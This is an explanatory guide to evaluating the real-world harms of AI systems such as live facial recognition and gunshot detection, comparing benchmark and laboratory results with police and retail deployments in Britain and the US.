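# Evaluating the harms of an AI system where it is used, when its benchmark scores look good

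## What a benchmark score tells you and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers, which researchers, developers and buyers use to score and compare AI systems. A face recognition benchmark, for instance, consists of photographs of people whose identities the testers know, and the score is the share that a system identifies correctly. Public bodies and companies rely on such scores when they decide whether to use a system in policing, medicine, tax collection or welfare. Evaluating the harms of a system in use is a separate task, which involves finding out whom the system affects where it is used, how often, and what then happens to them.

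Two face recognition systems can have the same accuracy but spread their mistakes differently across people. For example, border police might run one at an airport gate while a city force runs the other on a high street. Both use live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by in real time with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Most travellers pass the gate once or twice a year, so the mistakes there are spread over a large, changing group. On the high street, the same people pass the camera on their way to work, to the shops and home again, so most of the mistakes affect them.

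### Thresholds, errors and base rates

The software in such a camera computes a similarity score between each passing face and the images on the watchlist, and raises an alert when a score exceeds the match threshold, which the operator sets. At any threshold, the system can still flag someone who is not on the list (a false positive, or false alert) or fail to flag someone who is (a false negative, or miss). Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but increases misses. Testers therefore report both the true-positive identification rate, which is the share of passes by people on the watchlist that the system correctly flags, and the false-positive identification rate, which is the share of passes by everyone else that it flags.

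A single accuracy figure combines false positives and false negatives, so it can hide which groups are more affected by each. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of COMPAS, a US tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Its overall accuracy was similar for Black and White defendants, but journalists at ProPublica found that its mistakes about Black defendants were disproportionately scores that were too high. Comparing both error rates for each group reveals this problem.

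A benchmark score does not capture the effect of the base rate, which here is the share of passes by people who are actually on the watchlist. Both sites in the table have a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. These numbers are hypothetical, and the false-positive rate is much worse than the one British police now report.

| | Airport gate | High street |
|---|---|---|
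| Passes | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Different people passing | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Passes by people on the watchlist | 10 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 9 | 180 |
| Misses | 1 | 20 |
| False alerts | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 53% | 5% |
| False alerts per 1,000 people | 0.1 | 1 |

Both cameras produce the same number of false alerts because almost nobody who passes either one is on the list. At the airport, false alerts make up more than half of all alerts, and officers would soon distrust the camera. On the high street, only one alert in 19 is false, so the camera looks like a success, but people there can expect ten times as many false alerts per head as the travellers because they pass ten times as often. An officer deciding how to approach a stranger needs to know the share of alerts that are false, while someone who lives nearby has more reason to care about the rate per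 head.

Two British trials of live facial recognition had similar false-alert rates but very different numbers of arrests. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Metropolitan Police mounted cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at the two ends of Croydon's high street, in south London. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that more than 470,000 people walked past, with one false alert and 173 arrests. The British Transport Police, who cover the railways, tried the technology at busy London stations. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports more than 500,000 faces scanned, one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the civil liberties campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports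 one false alert and no correct ones after the first 330,000 faces.

Both forces saw roughly one false alert per half-million faces. In Croydon, fewer than one alert in 170 was false, assuming that a correct alert preceded each arrest. At the stations, the only alert as of June was false. The most likely explanation for the difference is a higher base rate of wanted people in Croydon. The Metropolitan Police chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot where earlier deployments had gone well, and built a new watchlist from police intelligence no more than 24 hours before each operation. Misses could also explain some of the gap, since neither tally includes wanted people who walked by without setting off an alert. And one false alert is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the true rate were three times as high, a trial of this size would still produce at most one false alert about one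 time in five.

### What the harm to a group depends on

The expected harm to a group of people is the product of how often its members encounter the system, how often the system flags them under the conditions where it is used, and how much harm follows from a flag. A benchmark measures only how often the system flags people, and it does so under test conditions.

Exposure is how often a person comes before the system. It depends on the deployment pattern, meaning where, when, how often and on whom an organisation runs the system. The Croydon trial had 24 separate operations, so anyone who shopped on the high street during all of them passed the cameras at least 24 times, while a visitor from another borough may have passed once. The Metropolitan Police give their total as a number of people, but the cameras presumably counted the same shopper again on each visit.

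What happens after a false flag varies widely. The one person wrongly flagged in Croydon had a brief exchange with officers and walked on. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the force's cameras wrongly flagged ten people across London in the year to September 2025, and that officers did not stop four of them and arrested none. A stop can still be frightening. *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) cites the case of Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, who faced an "aggressive" police stop in London in 2024 after a false match.

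The National Academies review *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) lists six known wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, all of Black people. Detroit police held Robert Williams for nearly 30 hours, and Nijeer Parks spent 11 days in a New Jersey jail. Nobody collects the data that would show how common such arrests are, and the review partly attributes several of the six to poor police procedure. In these cases, investigators were searching for a suspect after a crime, and no officer was standing beside the person to check the match, which may partly explain why it led to an arrest.

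The setting also determines which error does more harm. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) compares software that screens job applications with software that advises judges on pretrial release. If the screening software wrongly rejects an applicant, that person loses the chance at the job, but if it wrongly passes one, the employer has a little extra work. In court, a false positive can keep a person in jail, so a 90% score on both tasks would go with very different amounts of harm.

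An AI system can cause harm without making errors. The National Academies distinguish the harms of faulty technology from those of surveillance, such as people staying away from a lawful protest because cameras there could identify them. Surveillance harms grow as the technology improves, so harm can increase as benchmark scores rise.

### Four ways a good score can mislead

A good score can mislead because the system is used under different conditions from the test, because some people are more exposed to the system than others, because the "correct answers" come from skewed records, or because using the system changes the data. These problems have different remedies, and one system can have all of them.

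The most familiar problem is that test conditions differ from conditions of use. Canmetin and colleagues note that the best face recognition systems now reach 99.95% accuracy in the main US government benchmark, but its images are mostly mugshots, and the 14% meant to represent less controlled settings come from webcams at service desks. On a street, sunglasses, masks, patchy light, crowds and motion blur all make faces harder to recognize. A system that does well in an airport may do badly in the rain. Canmetin and colleagues conclude that such scores make the technology look better than it is. The Croydon count complicates that conclusion, at least for false alerts. Someone who took the remaining 0.05% as a false-alert rate would have predicted about 235 false alerts among 470,000 passes, but the police counted one. Operators choose their own thresholds and watchlists, so a benchmark score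 can make a system look either better or worse than it is in use. This comparison doesn't cover misses, because the Croydon figures don't count them.

Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Liu and colleagues report that when outside researchers tested the model, it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

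Uneven exposure to a face recognition system does harm even if its error rates are the same in use as in testing. The National Academies cite a Reuters investigation which found that Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, had put face recognition in more than 60 stores in mostly poor, minority neighbourhoods, where some managers asked wrongly matched customers to leave. Equal error rates across groups would not have helped those customers much, since shoppers elsewhere never faced the cameras. People are also exposed when their photos are in the database being searched. When detectives search mugshots after a crime, only people in the database can be falsely matched, and police do not remove mugshots when a case collapses or ends in acquittal. Groups that police arrest more often therefore face more of that risk, wherever they go.

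Skewed records are harder to spot, because the evaluation treats them as the correct answers. Liu and colleagues describe an American algorithm for enrolling patients in care, whose evaluators used the cost of past treatment as a proxy for medical need. The algorithm looked equally well calibrated across racial groups when judged against costs. But Black patients typically had lower costs than White patients with similar needs, because they faced barriers to getting care. When researchers used more direct measures of health, they found large disparities. Crime prediction has the same weakness when evaluators use re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending.

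Two bodies of research deal with records like these. Work on selective labels, mostly by statisticians, economists and computer scientists, covers outcomes that are known only if an earlier decision-maker acted in a certain way. For example, a court learns whether defendants would skip trial only if a judge releases them. Criminologists study how the time police officers spend in different places affects which offences enter police data. Liu and colleagues trace the concern about arrests and actual offending back to work from 1967.

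A system in use can also change the data that people later use to judge or update it, and a benchmark built before the system was deployed doesn't include those changes. The National Academies describe a feedback loop in which heavier surveillance of a neighbourhood leads officials to label it a high-crime area, and the label then justifies more surveillance. Selbst and colleagues call the broader phenomenon the ripple effect trap. Judges who see a risk score before ruling may defer to it, resist it, or slowly change their idea of what a hearing is for, and their later decisions become part of the next round of records.

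### What benchmarks are good for

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarks to the computer industry of the 1960s, when published results on standard tasks helped buyers choose without comparing vendors' features one by one. By 1976 the US government was using benchmark programs to choose its computers. Face recognition got its first shared test, FERET, in 1993. Before then, few developers had reported results on a common set of images, and the US standards agency saw no way to make informed comparisons among their products.

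Benchmarks are still useful. A shared test costs little to run and gives everyone the same cases. Speech recognition researchers who once had results twice a year could check an idea every hour. Benchmarks also help screen out weak systems. Test photographs are usually clearer than street footage, so software that confuses faces in good pictures is unlikely to do better on the street, and a police force would need a strong reason to try it on the public. In this respect, a failing score is more informative than a passing one. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that benchmarking prediction tools for courts, hospitals and schools is useful but gives only partial evidence of how a tool will perform.

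### Earlier statements of the problem

Critics have said for several years that benchmark scores don't carry over to new settings. In 2019, Selbst and colleagues named the portability trap, the mistake of assuming that a model built for one social setting will work in another. They pointed out that this can be a mistake even within a single field, since two court districts can differ too much for a model to transfer between them. They thought statistical methods for adapting a model to new data offer limited help, because those methods treat a change of setting as only a shift in the distribution of features and labels. This leaves out other differences, such as how judges in a new district may treat the model's scores.

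In 2021, Raji and colleagues criticised the "general" benchmarks that developers cite as proof of broad ability. Their main examples were ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English language tasks. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. They also cited the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's point that 80% accuracy may be fine for sorting irises, but anyone about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or better. They advised tying benchmarks to concrete, well-defined tasks and adding other methods, such as audits and error analysis.

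Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper goes beyond benchmarks by treating the introduction of a prediction tool as a policy change and examining how decisions and outcomes differ as a result. Its many contributors include Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of Selbst's co-authors. One of the paper's cases is a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a pretrial risk score. After the law, judges released more defendants overall without a cash bond, but the gap between Black and White defendants, which had been negligible, grew. Among defendants the tool rated low or moderate risk, leniency increased more for White defendants than for Black defendants with the same rating.

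## Compare the test conditions with the conditions of use

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. Two research teams have since tested the software. The *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, gives a true-positive identification rate of 89%. A University of Cambridge team found a rate of 50.7%, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. In Essex, the cameras would miss about one wanted person in nine at the laboratory's rate and about half at the Cambridge rate.

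To decide which figure applies to a particular street, an evaluator has to compare how each team ran its test with how the police run the cameras.

### How the two teams ran their tests

The laboratory tested the software on recordings made in the summer of 2022, when 401 volunteers mixed with the crowds at five police deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. The volunteers were actors, film extras and police cadets. Each walked past the cameras about ten times, and staff scanned a badge on every lap, so the researchers knew how often people had passed even when the software failed to detect a face. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) first used this footage to test NEC's software, and the National Physical Laboratory (2025) reused it to test an algorithm from Idemia, so buyers can compare the two suppliers on the same faces.

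For the Corsight test, staff ran the videos against a watchlist of the volunteers' photographs and about 180,000 custody images. They then removed the volunteers' photographs and ran the videos again, so any alert triggered by a volunteer had to be false. At threshold 55, which Essex Police also use, the software correctly identified volunteers on 89.3% of passes. It raised seven false alerts in almost 4,000 passes. From this, the laboratory estimated that a list of 18,000 images would produce one false alert in about 5,700 passes.

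The identification rate is much more certain than the false-alert rate, because only three volunteers set off a false alert. The rates for each group imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven false alerts, about one every two walks. She presumably looks like someone on the list. One more or one fewer volunteer who resembled someone on the list would have changed the estimated false-alert rate considerably.

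The Cambridge team tested the cameras during a real deployment in Chelmsford, where 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). The test took place in February 2025, according to Detective Superintendent Jennings's *Equality impact assessment* (2026). Essex Police published the team's report, *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence* (2026), by Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey.

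### What could explain the gap

Street conditions are the obvious explanation for a gap of 39 percentage points, but a different threshold, watchlist or software version could also cause it.

Both results are for a threshold of 55, so the threshold doesn't explain the gap unless the scoring changed between versions of the software. A threshold value is meaningful only for the software it belongs to. In an earlier impact assessment, Essex Police planned to set its threshold at 0.6 or above to keep false alerts even across groups. Biometric Update reports that Big Brother Watch traced this figure to the laboratory's test of the NEC software, which Essex doesn't use.

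The length of the watchlist is an unlikely cause. A longer list makes the system miss a wanted person only when someone else's photograph on the list scores higher than their own. This is rare enough that the laboratory treats the identification rate as the same for 1,800 images and 180,000. According to Jennings, Essex watchlists hold about 2,000 people on average. If the Cambridge team used a list of that length, identification should have been slightly easier than in the laboratory's test.

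The software version is harder to rule out. The laboratory tested Apollo 4. Jennings does not say which version the Cambridge test used, but writes that Corsight altered the algorithm afterwards to reduce differences between groups. Some of the gap could therefore come from newer software. The Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises Essex Police, suggested that the force talk to both teams together to try to find out why their results differ.

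The laboratory's test was also easier than police use in several ways. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as the video, and showed them facing the camera in even light, without glasses or masks. They were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras and not to bunch together. All five days were sunny. Police watchlists include old custody pictures and photographs from families, and people on a winter street may be wearing scarves or hoods and looking at their phones.

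Essex's false alerts show why the watchlist photographs matter. The force had recorded four by February 2026. Jennings traces two to very small or low-resolution images. A third came from a picture of reasonable quality and scored 55.19, just above the threshold. The fourth came from a large, sharp photograph of a missing child, taken from the side, which scored 75.46 against a passer-by. In the laboratory's test, no false alert scored above 61, but that test used front-facing photographs, so it could not have revealed the risk from photographs taken from the side. The force now rejects watchlist pictures in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide, but this rule won't exclude a sharp picture taken from the side.

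### What happened on Essex streets

A check by Essex Police supports the lower identification rate. At Southend on 19 October 2024, the cameras raised five alerts, one of them false. Officers later reran the footage with the threshold at 40, and the software flagged four more people who appeared to be on the watchlist, though the officers could not be certain. If all four were on it, the live system had found four out of at least eight. The sample is tiny, but the result is closer to Cambridge's than to the laboratory's. In the laboratory's footage, lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 raised the identification rate by only six points.

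The false-alert figures differ too, but here the results were better in use than in the laboratory. Jennings counts four false alerts among about 2.59 million faces across 76 deployments. With a list of 2,000, the laboratory's estimate would predict about 50. Corsight has reported no false matches in a further 353,000 faces since police restarted the cameras in April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

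The laboratory's estimate could be several times too high, because it depends on three people. But both differences would also make sense if faces on Essex streets get lower similarity scores because they are blurred, badly lit or partly covered. The software would then miss more wanted people and raise fewer false alerts, just as if someone had raised the threshold. A very low false-alert rate can therefore mean that the software is recognizing few people.

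For planning in Essex, the Cambridge figure is the better starting point, because it comes from the force's own cameras on an Essex street. But it may already be out of date, because both tests came before the force changed the software's settings. After three false alerts in August 2025, the force raised the size below which the software ignores passing faces from 50 pixels to 60. This should reduce false alerts but may cause more misses.

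### Differences between days and between groups

Even in good weather, the laboratory's results varied from day to day. On Oxford Street, the software identified volunteers on 84% of passes on 7 July 2022, 91% on 14 July and 85% on 16 July. At Piccadilly Circus on 28 July, the rate was 93%. The software missed volunteers more than twice as often on the worst day as on the best. Crowd size doesn't explain this in any simple way, since about 24,000 people passed on the worst day and about 35,000 on 14 July, when the rate was 91%.

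The range between days was slightly wider than the range between demographic groups, which ran from 86% for White men to 94% for Black men. The laboratory found the variation between days statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce differences that large less than 5% of the time. It did not find the variation between groups significant.

More Black volunteers came on 28 July, when the software worked best, than on any other date. Some of the apparent advantage for Black volunteers may therefore come from the conditions that day, and some of the good result at Piccadilly Circus may come from who was there. Comparing groups within each day would help to separate the effects of day and group, although the groups would be small, with 45 to 136 volunteers a day.

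### Why only one team found a significant difference

Both teams found that the software identified Black men best. In the Cambridge test, it correctly identified about 10 more Black people than White people for every 100 of each who passed, a statistically significant difference. In the laboratory's test, the difference between Black and White volunteers was 3.2 percentage points.

One would expect a smaller difference when the system is working well. At a 50% identification rate, many faces score close to the threshold, so a small change in scores turns many misses into matches. At 90%, most faces score well above it. If scores follow a bell curve, a change that lifts one group from 50% to 60% would lift another from 88% to only about 92%. The software could therefore favour Black faces by a similar amount in both tests.

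The choice of statistical test also matters. The laboratory tested whether the rates for all six combinations of ethnicity and gender differed by more than chance would explain. If the groups were the same, differences this large would still appear about 15% of the time, so the laboratory called them not significant. But Black men and White men were 7.8 points apart, with a standard error of about 2.5 points, which would have been significant if the laboratory had planned to compare only those two groups. Choosing the highest and lowest of six groups after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence, so the laboratory had a good reason to test them all together, but its result doesn't show that the groups were equal.

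At threshold 40, the laboratory again found a difference of 3.2 points between Black and White volunteers, but this time the variation by ethnicity was statistically significant because individual volunteers' rates varied less.

Counting repeated passes by the same person as separate observations can make a study's results look more certain than they are. The laboratory averaged each volunteer's passes before comparing groups, so it treated its sample as 401 people. The Cambridge test had 2,251 observations, of which 536 were of Black participants, according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. If every participant made the same number of passes, those 536 observations came from only about 45 people. An evaluator who uses the Cambridge result should check whether the analysis accounted for repeated passes by the same person.

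### When better recognition means more stops

A correct alert can lead to a stop just as a false one can, so a higher identification rate for Black people can expose them to more stops, even if it may look like progress over earlier face recognition systems, which often worked worst on Black women. Suppose that 100 Black people and 100 White people on a watchlist each walk past once, and the system correctly identifies 60 of the Black people and 50 of the White people, with no false alerts. Officers will receive 20% more alerts about Black people than about White people. Bland told Wilding and Booth that offenders who pass the Essex cameras are more likely to be identified if they are Black, and that this needs further investigation.

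The difference in identification rates means that two people wanted for the same offence have different chances of arrest. That isn't harmless, even if the police want to find everyone on the list. Missing too many White suspects would be a reason to improve the system for White faces. For missing people, however, a higher identification rate is a benefit, so the effect on each group depends on why its members are on the list.

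The laboratory's test of fairness, which it calls equitability, focuses mainly on people who are not on the watchlist and gives false alerts more weight than misses. A system can pass it and still lead to unequal stops. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* reports that the force's own review found no disparity between groups after an alert, a stop or an arrest. But that review can't show who was on the watchlist and walked past without an alert, and the Cambridge team found the difference between groups in those misses.

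The Cambridge team suggested lowering the threshold below 55, but the laboratory's results give two reasons for caution. The difference in identification between Black and White volunteers was no smaller at 40 than at 55. Also, at 40, with 180,000 images on the list, the software raised false alerts on 7% of passes by Black volunteers and 0.3% of passes by White volunteers.

### Longer watchlists produce more false alerts

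Each photograph on a watchlist is another chance for a stranger to be matched by mistake. If each of *N* photographs has the same small chance *p* of matching a given passer-by, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When this is small, it is close to *N* × *p*, so ten times as many photographs produce about ten times as many false alerts. The laboratory's rate of 0.17% with 180,000 images implies that *p* is about 1 in 100 million. The same calculation gives one false alert in 5,700 passes for a list of 18,000 images, and one in 57,000 for a list of 1,800.

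A false-alert rate is easy to misread without the length of the list. Essex Police says on its website that the chance of a false alert is less than 0.2%, which it equates with fewer than one in 57,000 faces. But 0.2% is one in 500. The percentage appears to come from the laboratory's result for a list of 180,000 images, and the ratio from its estimate for a list of 1,800.

List length also affects the choice of threshold. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, told the force that lowering the threshold to 51 would increase identifications by 1.7% and false alarms by 0.23%, and that this was not necessarily worthwhile. The 0.23% fits the laboratory's results for a list of 180,000 images. With a list of 2,000, the lower threshold would add about 2.6 false alerts per 100,000 passes. Taylor's conclusion still holds, because so few passers-by are on the list. Essex cameras have raised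 about 14 correct alerts per 100,000 faces, so the lower threshold would add less than one correct alert per 100,000.

Whether the laboratory considers the software fair can even depend on the length of the list. The laboratory accepts a statistically significant difference between groups if the effect on people is negligible, and one of its guides is the College of Policing's suggestion of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 passes. At threshold 50, Black women had the highest false-alert rate. The laboratory estimates that rate at about one in 375 passes with 18,000 images on the list, which is above the suggested limit. With 1,800 images, it would be about one in 3,700, which is within the limit, although Black women would have the same disadvantage relative to other groups.

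### The people on the list affect who gets false alerts

Face recognition software is more likely to confuse two people of the same ethnicity, gender and age than two people who differ in these respects. Members of a group with more photographs on the watchlist are therefore likely to trigger more false alerts, even if they have never had contact with the police.

Consider a hypothetical list of 18,000 images, divided between groups A and B. A passer-by has a 5 in 100 million chance of falsely matching each image of someone in their own group, and a tenth of that chance for each image of someone in the other group. With 9,000 images of each group, both have the same false-alert rate:

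9,000 × 0.00000005 + 9,000 × 0.000000005 = 0.000495

This is about one in 2,000 passes, close to the laboratory's estimate for threshold 50. If the police change the list to 75% group A and 25% group B, the calculation for a member of A uses 13,500 images from their own group and 4,500 from the other. For a member of B, the numbers are reversed.

| False alerts per 100,000 passes | Even list | 75% A, 25% B |
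|---|---|---|
| Group A | 49.5 | 69.8 |
| Group B | 49.5 | 29.3 |

The algorithm hasn't changed, but members of A now get about 2.4 times as many false alerts per pass as members of B. If both groups pass equally often, the total number of false alerts stays the same, so someone who looked only at the total would not notice the change.

The laboratory's list held about 30,000 images for each gender in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and White). This balance removes the effect of the list's make-up, which makes it easier to study the algorithm itself. At threshold 50, the system still gave false alerts on 1.7% of passes by Black volunteers and none by White volunteers, a difference that the number of photographs of each group can't explain. In police use, the difference would rise or fall with the share of Black people on the list.

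The Cambridge results on false alerts are less clear. Four of the six false identifications involved Black participants, who made up 23.8% of the observations. If the six were independent, chance alone would produce four or more involving Black participants about 3% of the time. According to Briefly, the report describes the finding as suggestive, whereas Jennings writes that there was no disparity in incorrect identifications. The overall rate of false identifications, six in 2,251 or about one in 375, is also far higher than the rate Essex has recorded in use, so some of the six may have occurred at thresholds below 55.

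Essex Police fill their watchlists from crime data and intelligence, and say they do not record the lists' demographic make-up except for occasional special analyses. One of the three Cambridge studies examined who appears on the lists, but the force builds a new list for each deployment, so one study can't replace a regular count. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, recommends that forces routinely test for bias from watchlist make-up as well as from the technology.

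### A checklist of conditions

The table compares the laboratory's test with how Essex Police use the cameras. An evaluator can make the same comparison for another system by replacing the entries.

| Condition | Laboratory test | Use in Essex |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Five bright, sunny summer days | Outdoors, in summer and winter |
| Camera angle | Two street cameras, with volunteers not looking down at phones | Cameras on police vans, with people looking anywhere |
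| Crowd | About 7,000 to 38,000 people a day | About 1,000 to 33,000 faces per deployment in recent figures |
| Age range | Volunteers aged 12 to 76 | Passers-by of any age |
| Watchlist photographs | Front-facing, from the same day | Police or family pictures, some several years old |
| Watchlist size | 180,000, with estimates for 18,000 and 1,800 | About 2,000 |
| Watchlist make-up | Equal numbers from six groups | Varies, with no routine count by group |
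| Threshold | 35 to 70 | 55 |
| Software | Apollo 4 | Corsight software, with changes since the Cambridge test |

Some of the differences matter more than others. The evaluator can easily adjust for a change in list length with the calculation above. No comparable formula exists for winter light or a badly placed camera, so the evaluator needs to test the software under those conditions. The difference in age range is smaller, but the laboratory's results do not include a false match rate for children under 12, who also pass the cameras.

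Tests by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cover some of these conditions. In its 2019 tests of searches against a database of mugshots, NIST counted a false positive whenever the software returned any match above the threshold for someone not in the database. The laboratory counts false alerts the same way. NIST calculated results at 1,280 or more thresholds, so a buyer can see how errors change with the setting. But its tests use stored photographs, which in the main benchmark are still mostly mugshots, so they don't measure how well a camera works with a moving crowd or street lighting. A national mugshot database also has a different make-up from a local watchlist.

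Before the two British tests, Essex Police relied partly on NIST figures that Corsight had supplied. Jennings lists false-match rates from about one in 2,000 for White women to one in 909 for Black women, and describes the difference, 0.0006, as the lowest of any algorithm at the time. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST holds no information to support Corsight's figures. Even if the figures are correct, they apply to comparing one pair of photographs, at a threshold that gives White men a false-match rate of one in 1,000. At that threshold, with a list of 2,000 images, the software would flag about 86% of White men who were not on the list. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how the software treats different groups at the much stricter setting used on the street. The small difference is also misleading, because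 by these rates the software falsely matched Black women 2.2 times as often as White women.

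## Find out where the system is used and on whom

The error rates from the two tests of Essex's software apply only to people who walk past a camera. An evaluator therefore needs to find out where and when an organisation runs the system, and who is there at the time. Some organisations publish enough information to work this out. Others keep the locations secret, so the evaluator has to combine contracts, leaks and direct observation.

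| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment logs | Dates, places, hours, faces scanned, alerts | Who passed, and how often the same people came back | Street surveys and counts from a sample of footage |
| Contracts and freedom-of-information records | The product, the area covered, the dates and the price | Exact sites, and use outside the contract dates | Invoices, emails and site visits |
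| Lists of sensor locations | Exact sites on one date | Later changes, and whether the sensors are switched on | Contract dates and questions to the city |
| Independent measurement | Where equipment or officers are in practice | Anything the method can't detect, such as unmarked cars | A second method, or known totals |

Deployment logs count the same person again on each visit, so an evaluator also needs to run a short survey, asking passers-by how often they come and which ethnic group they belong to. The survey should cover the same hours as the cameras, because the crowd on a high street on a weekday morning differs from the crowd on a Saturday night.

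### Rite Aid's face recognition cameras

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of American stores from October 2012 to July 2020, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*. It did not tell customers about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it to customers or the media. The most detailed account is a court complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023), a US consumer protection regulator. The complaint cites Rite Aid's own alert records. Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations but settled, accepting a five-year ban on using face recognition for security or surveillance.

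About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in plurality-White areas, where White people were the largest group. Among the stores with face recognition, about 60% were in areas where another group was the largest. If the chain had 1,000 stores and 100 of them had the system, then 40 of the 800 stores in plurality-White areas would have it (5%), compared with 60 of the other 200 (30%). Stores in the other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have face recognition, whatever the real totals were.

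Part of this gap probably comes from the choice of cities. Rite Aid installed most of the cameras in and around large cities such as New York, Los Angeles and Detroit, and gave priority to "urban" areas and stores on public transport routes. Comparing stores within the same cities removes that part. Reuters (2020) sent journalists to all 75 Rite Aid stores in Manhattan and central Los Angeles to look for the cameras and interview staff. They found the cameras in 33 stores, including 17 of the 25 in poorer areas, as Gizmodo reported. Stores in poorer areas were nearly three times as likely to have the cameras as stores in richer areas, so the choice of neighbourhood mattered too.

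Reuters used census figures to describe the area around each store, within a quarter of a mile in Manhattan and three-quarters of a mile in Los Angeles. Those figures cover residents, but a shop beside a busy station may serve mostly commuters.

The FTC gives no false-match rate for any type of area, and a reliable one could not have been calculated from Rite Aid's records. The company's first system had no way to record whether an alert was correct. The second did, but employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of the alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. The FTC does report that alerts in plurality-Black and plurality-Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, and that alerts with low scores were more often false. In its press release, the FTC goes further and says that false positives were more likely in those areas. That is a reasonable inference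 from the scores, but the size of the difference is unknown.

Location data can expose some false alerts even if nobody records outcomes. In the same months, the system raised more than 2,000 alerts so close in time to an alert for the same watchlist entry in a distant city that one person could not plausibly have caused both. A photograph that staff in the Bronx added in May 2020 triggered more than 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of all the system's alerts in that period. Over 99% of the photograph's alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles, so a bad photograph taken in one city can harm shoppers on the other side of the country. Checking locations gives only a minimum count of false alerts, because a false match a few streets from the original store looks plausible.

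Most watchlist entries carried an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. For entries that called only for observation or customer service, employees recorded asking people to leave more often than observing them. In thousands of cases, they asked someone to leave because of an entry with no name, so they could not have checked the match by asking for the person's name.

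Staff followed wrongly flagged customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families and stopped them from buying medicine. They searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another case, they called the police about a Black woman whom the software had matched to a photograph of, in employees' words, "a white lady with blonde hair". The FTC does not count how many customers were treated in each of these ways, so an evaluator can compare how many stores had cameras in different areas, but not how much harm followed an alert.

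### Where gunshot sensors are

ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system sold by the company SoundThinking, uses microphones to locate sounds that may be gunfire. According to the NYPD (2026), New York's police department, the microphones sit high above the street, and at least three must pick up a sound before the system treats it as a possible gunshot. Company staff review the recording and alert the police if they think it is gunfire. For residents, being exposed to the system means that officers arrive believing someone nearby has just fired a gun.

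SoundThinking does not disclose the exact locations of its sensors even to the NYPD, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. In February 2024, the magazine WIRED published locations from a leaked document. Jannene (2024), in *See Where Milwaukee's Secret ShotSpotter Sensors Are*, reports that the leak covered 25,580 sensors, and that nearly 70% of people in neighbourhoods with at least one sensor were Black or Latino. An evaluator would need to compare this with the percentage for all residents of the cities that use the system. If that percentage were 60%, the 70% would mostly reflect which cities bought the system, whereas if it were 35%, the 70% would mostly reflect where those cities put the sensors.

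A SoundThinking executive told WIRED that the company consults police and places sensors based on where gun violence is common. Evidence from Milwaukee partly supports this. Police there choose the area and the company chooses the exact spots. Jannene found that the system covered the areas with the most homicides and other shootings, but left out parts of the northwest side that also had substantial shooting rates. No sensor was in a majority-White neighbourhood. Even if gun violence fully explained the placement, people living near the sensors would still experience most of the false alerts.

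Leaked lists can be out of date. All the Cleveland sensors on WIRED's map were in one police district, in neighbourhoods that were more than 92% Black. Axios' *Cleveland's mapped ShotSpotter sensors were from pilot before citywide expansion* (2024) found that these sensors were from a three-year pilot. The city had since spent $2.7 million to extend the system. The city and the company confirmed that sensors were now in all five districts, so the map alone overstated how concentrated they were.

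Contracts can show how widely a system is used. New York's, for example, show that SoundThinking's coverage there grew from about 15 square miles in 2014 to more than 90. But contracts can also understate exposure, because a system may keep running after its contract ends. *Missed Shots*, an Online Journalism Awards entry, used leaked emails and public records to show that SoundThinking had kept sensors running in cities that had cancelled their contracts, and had sometimes still given police reports of gunshot alerts.

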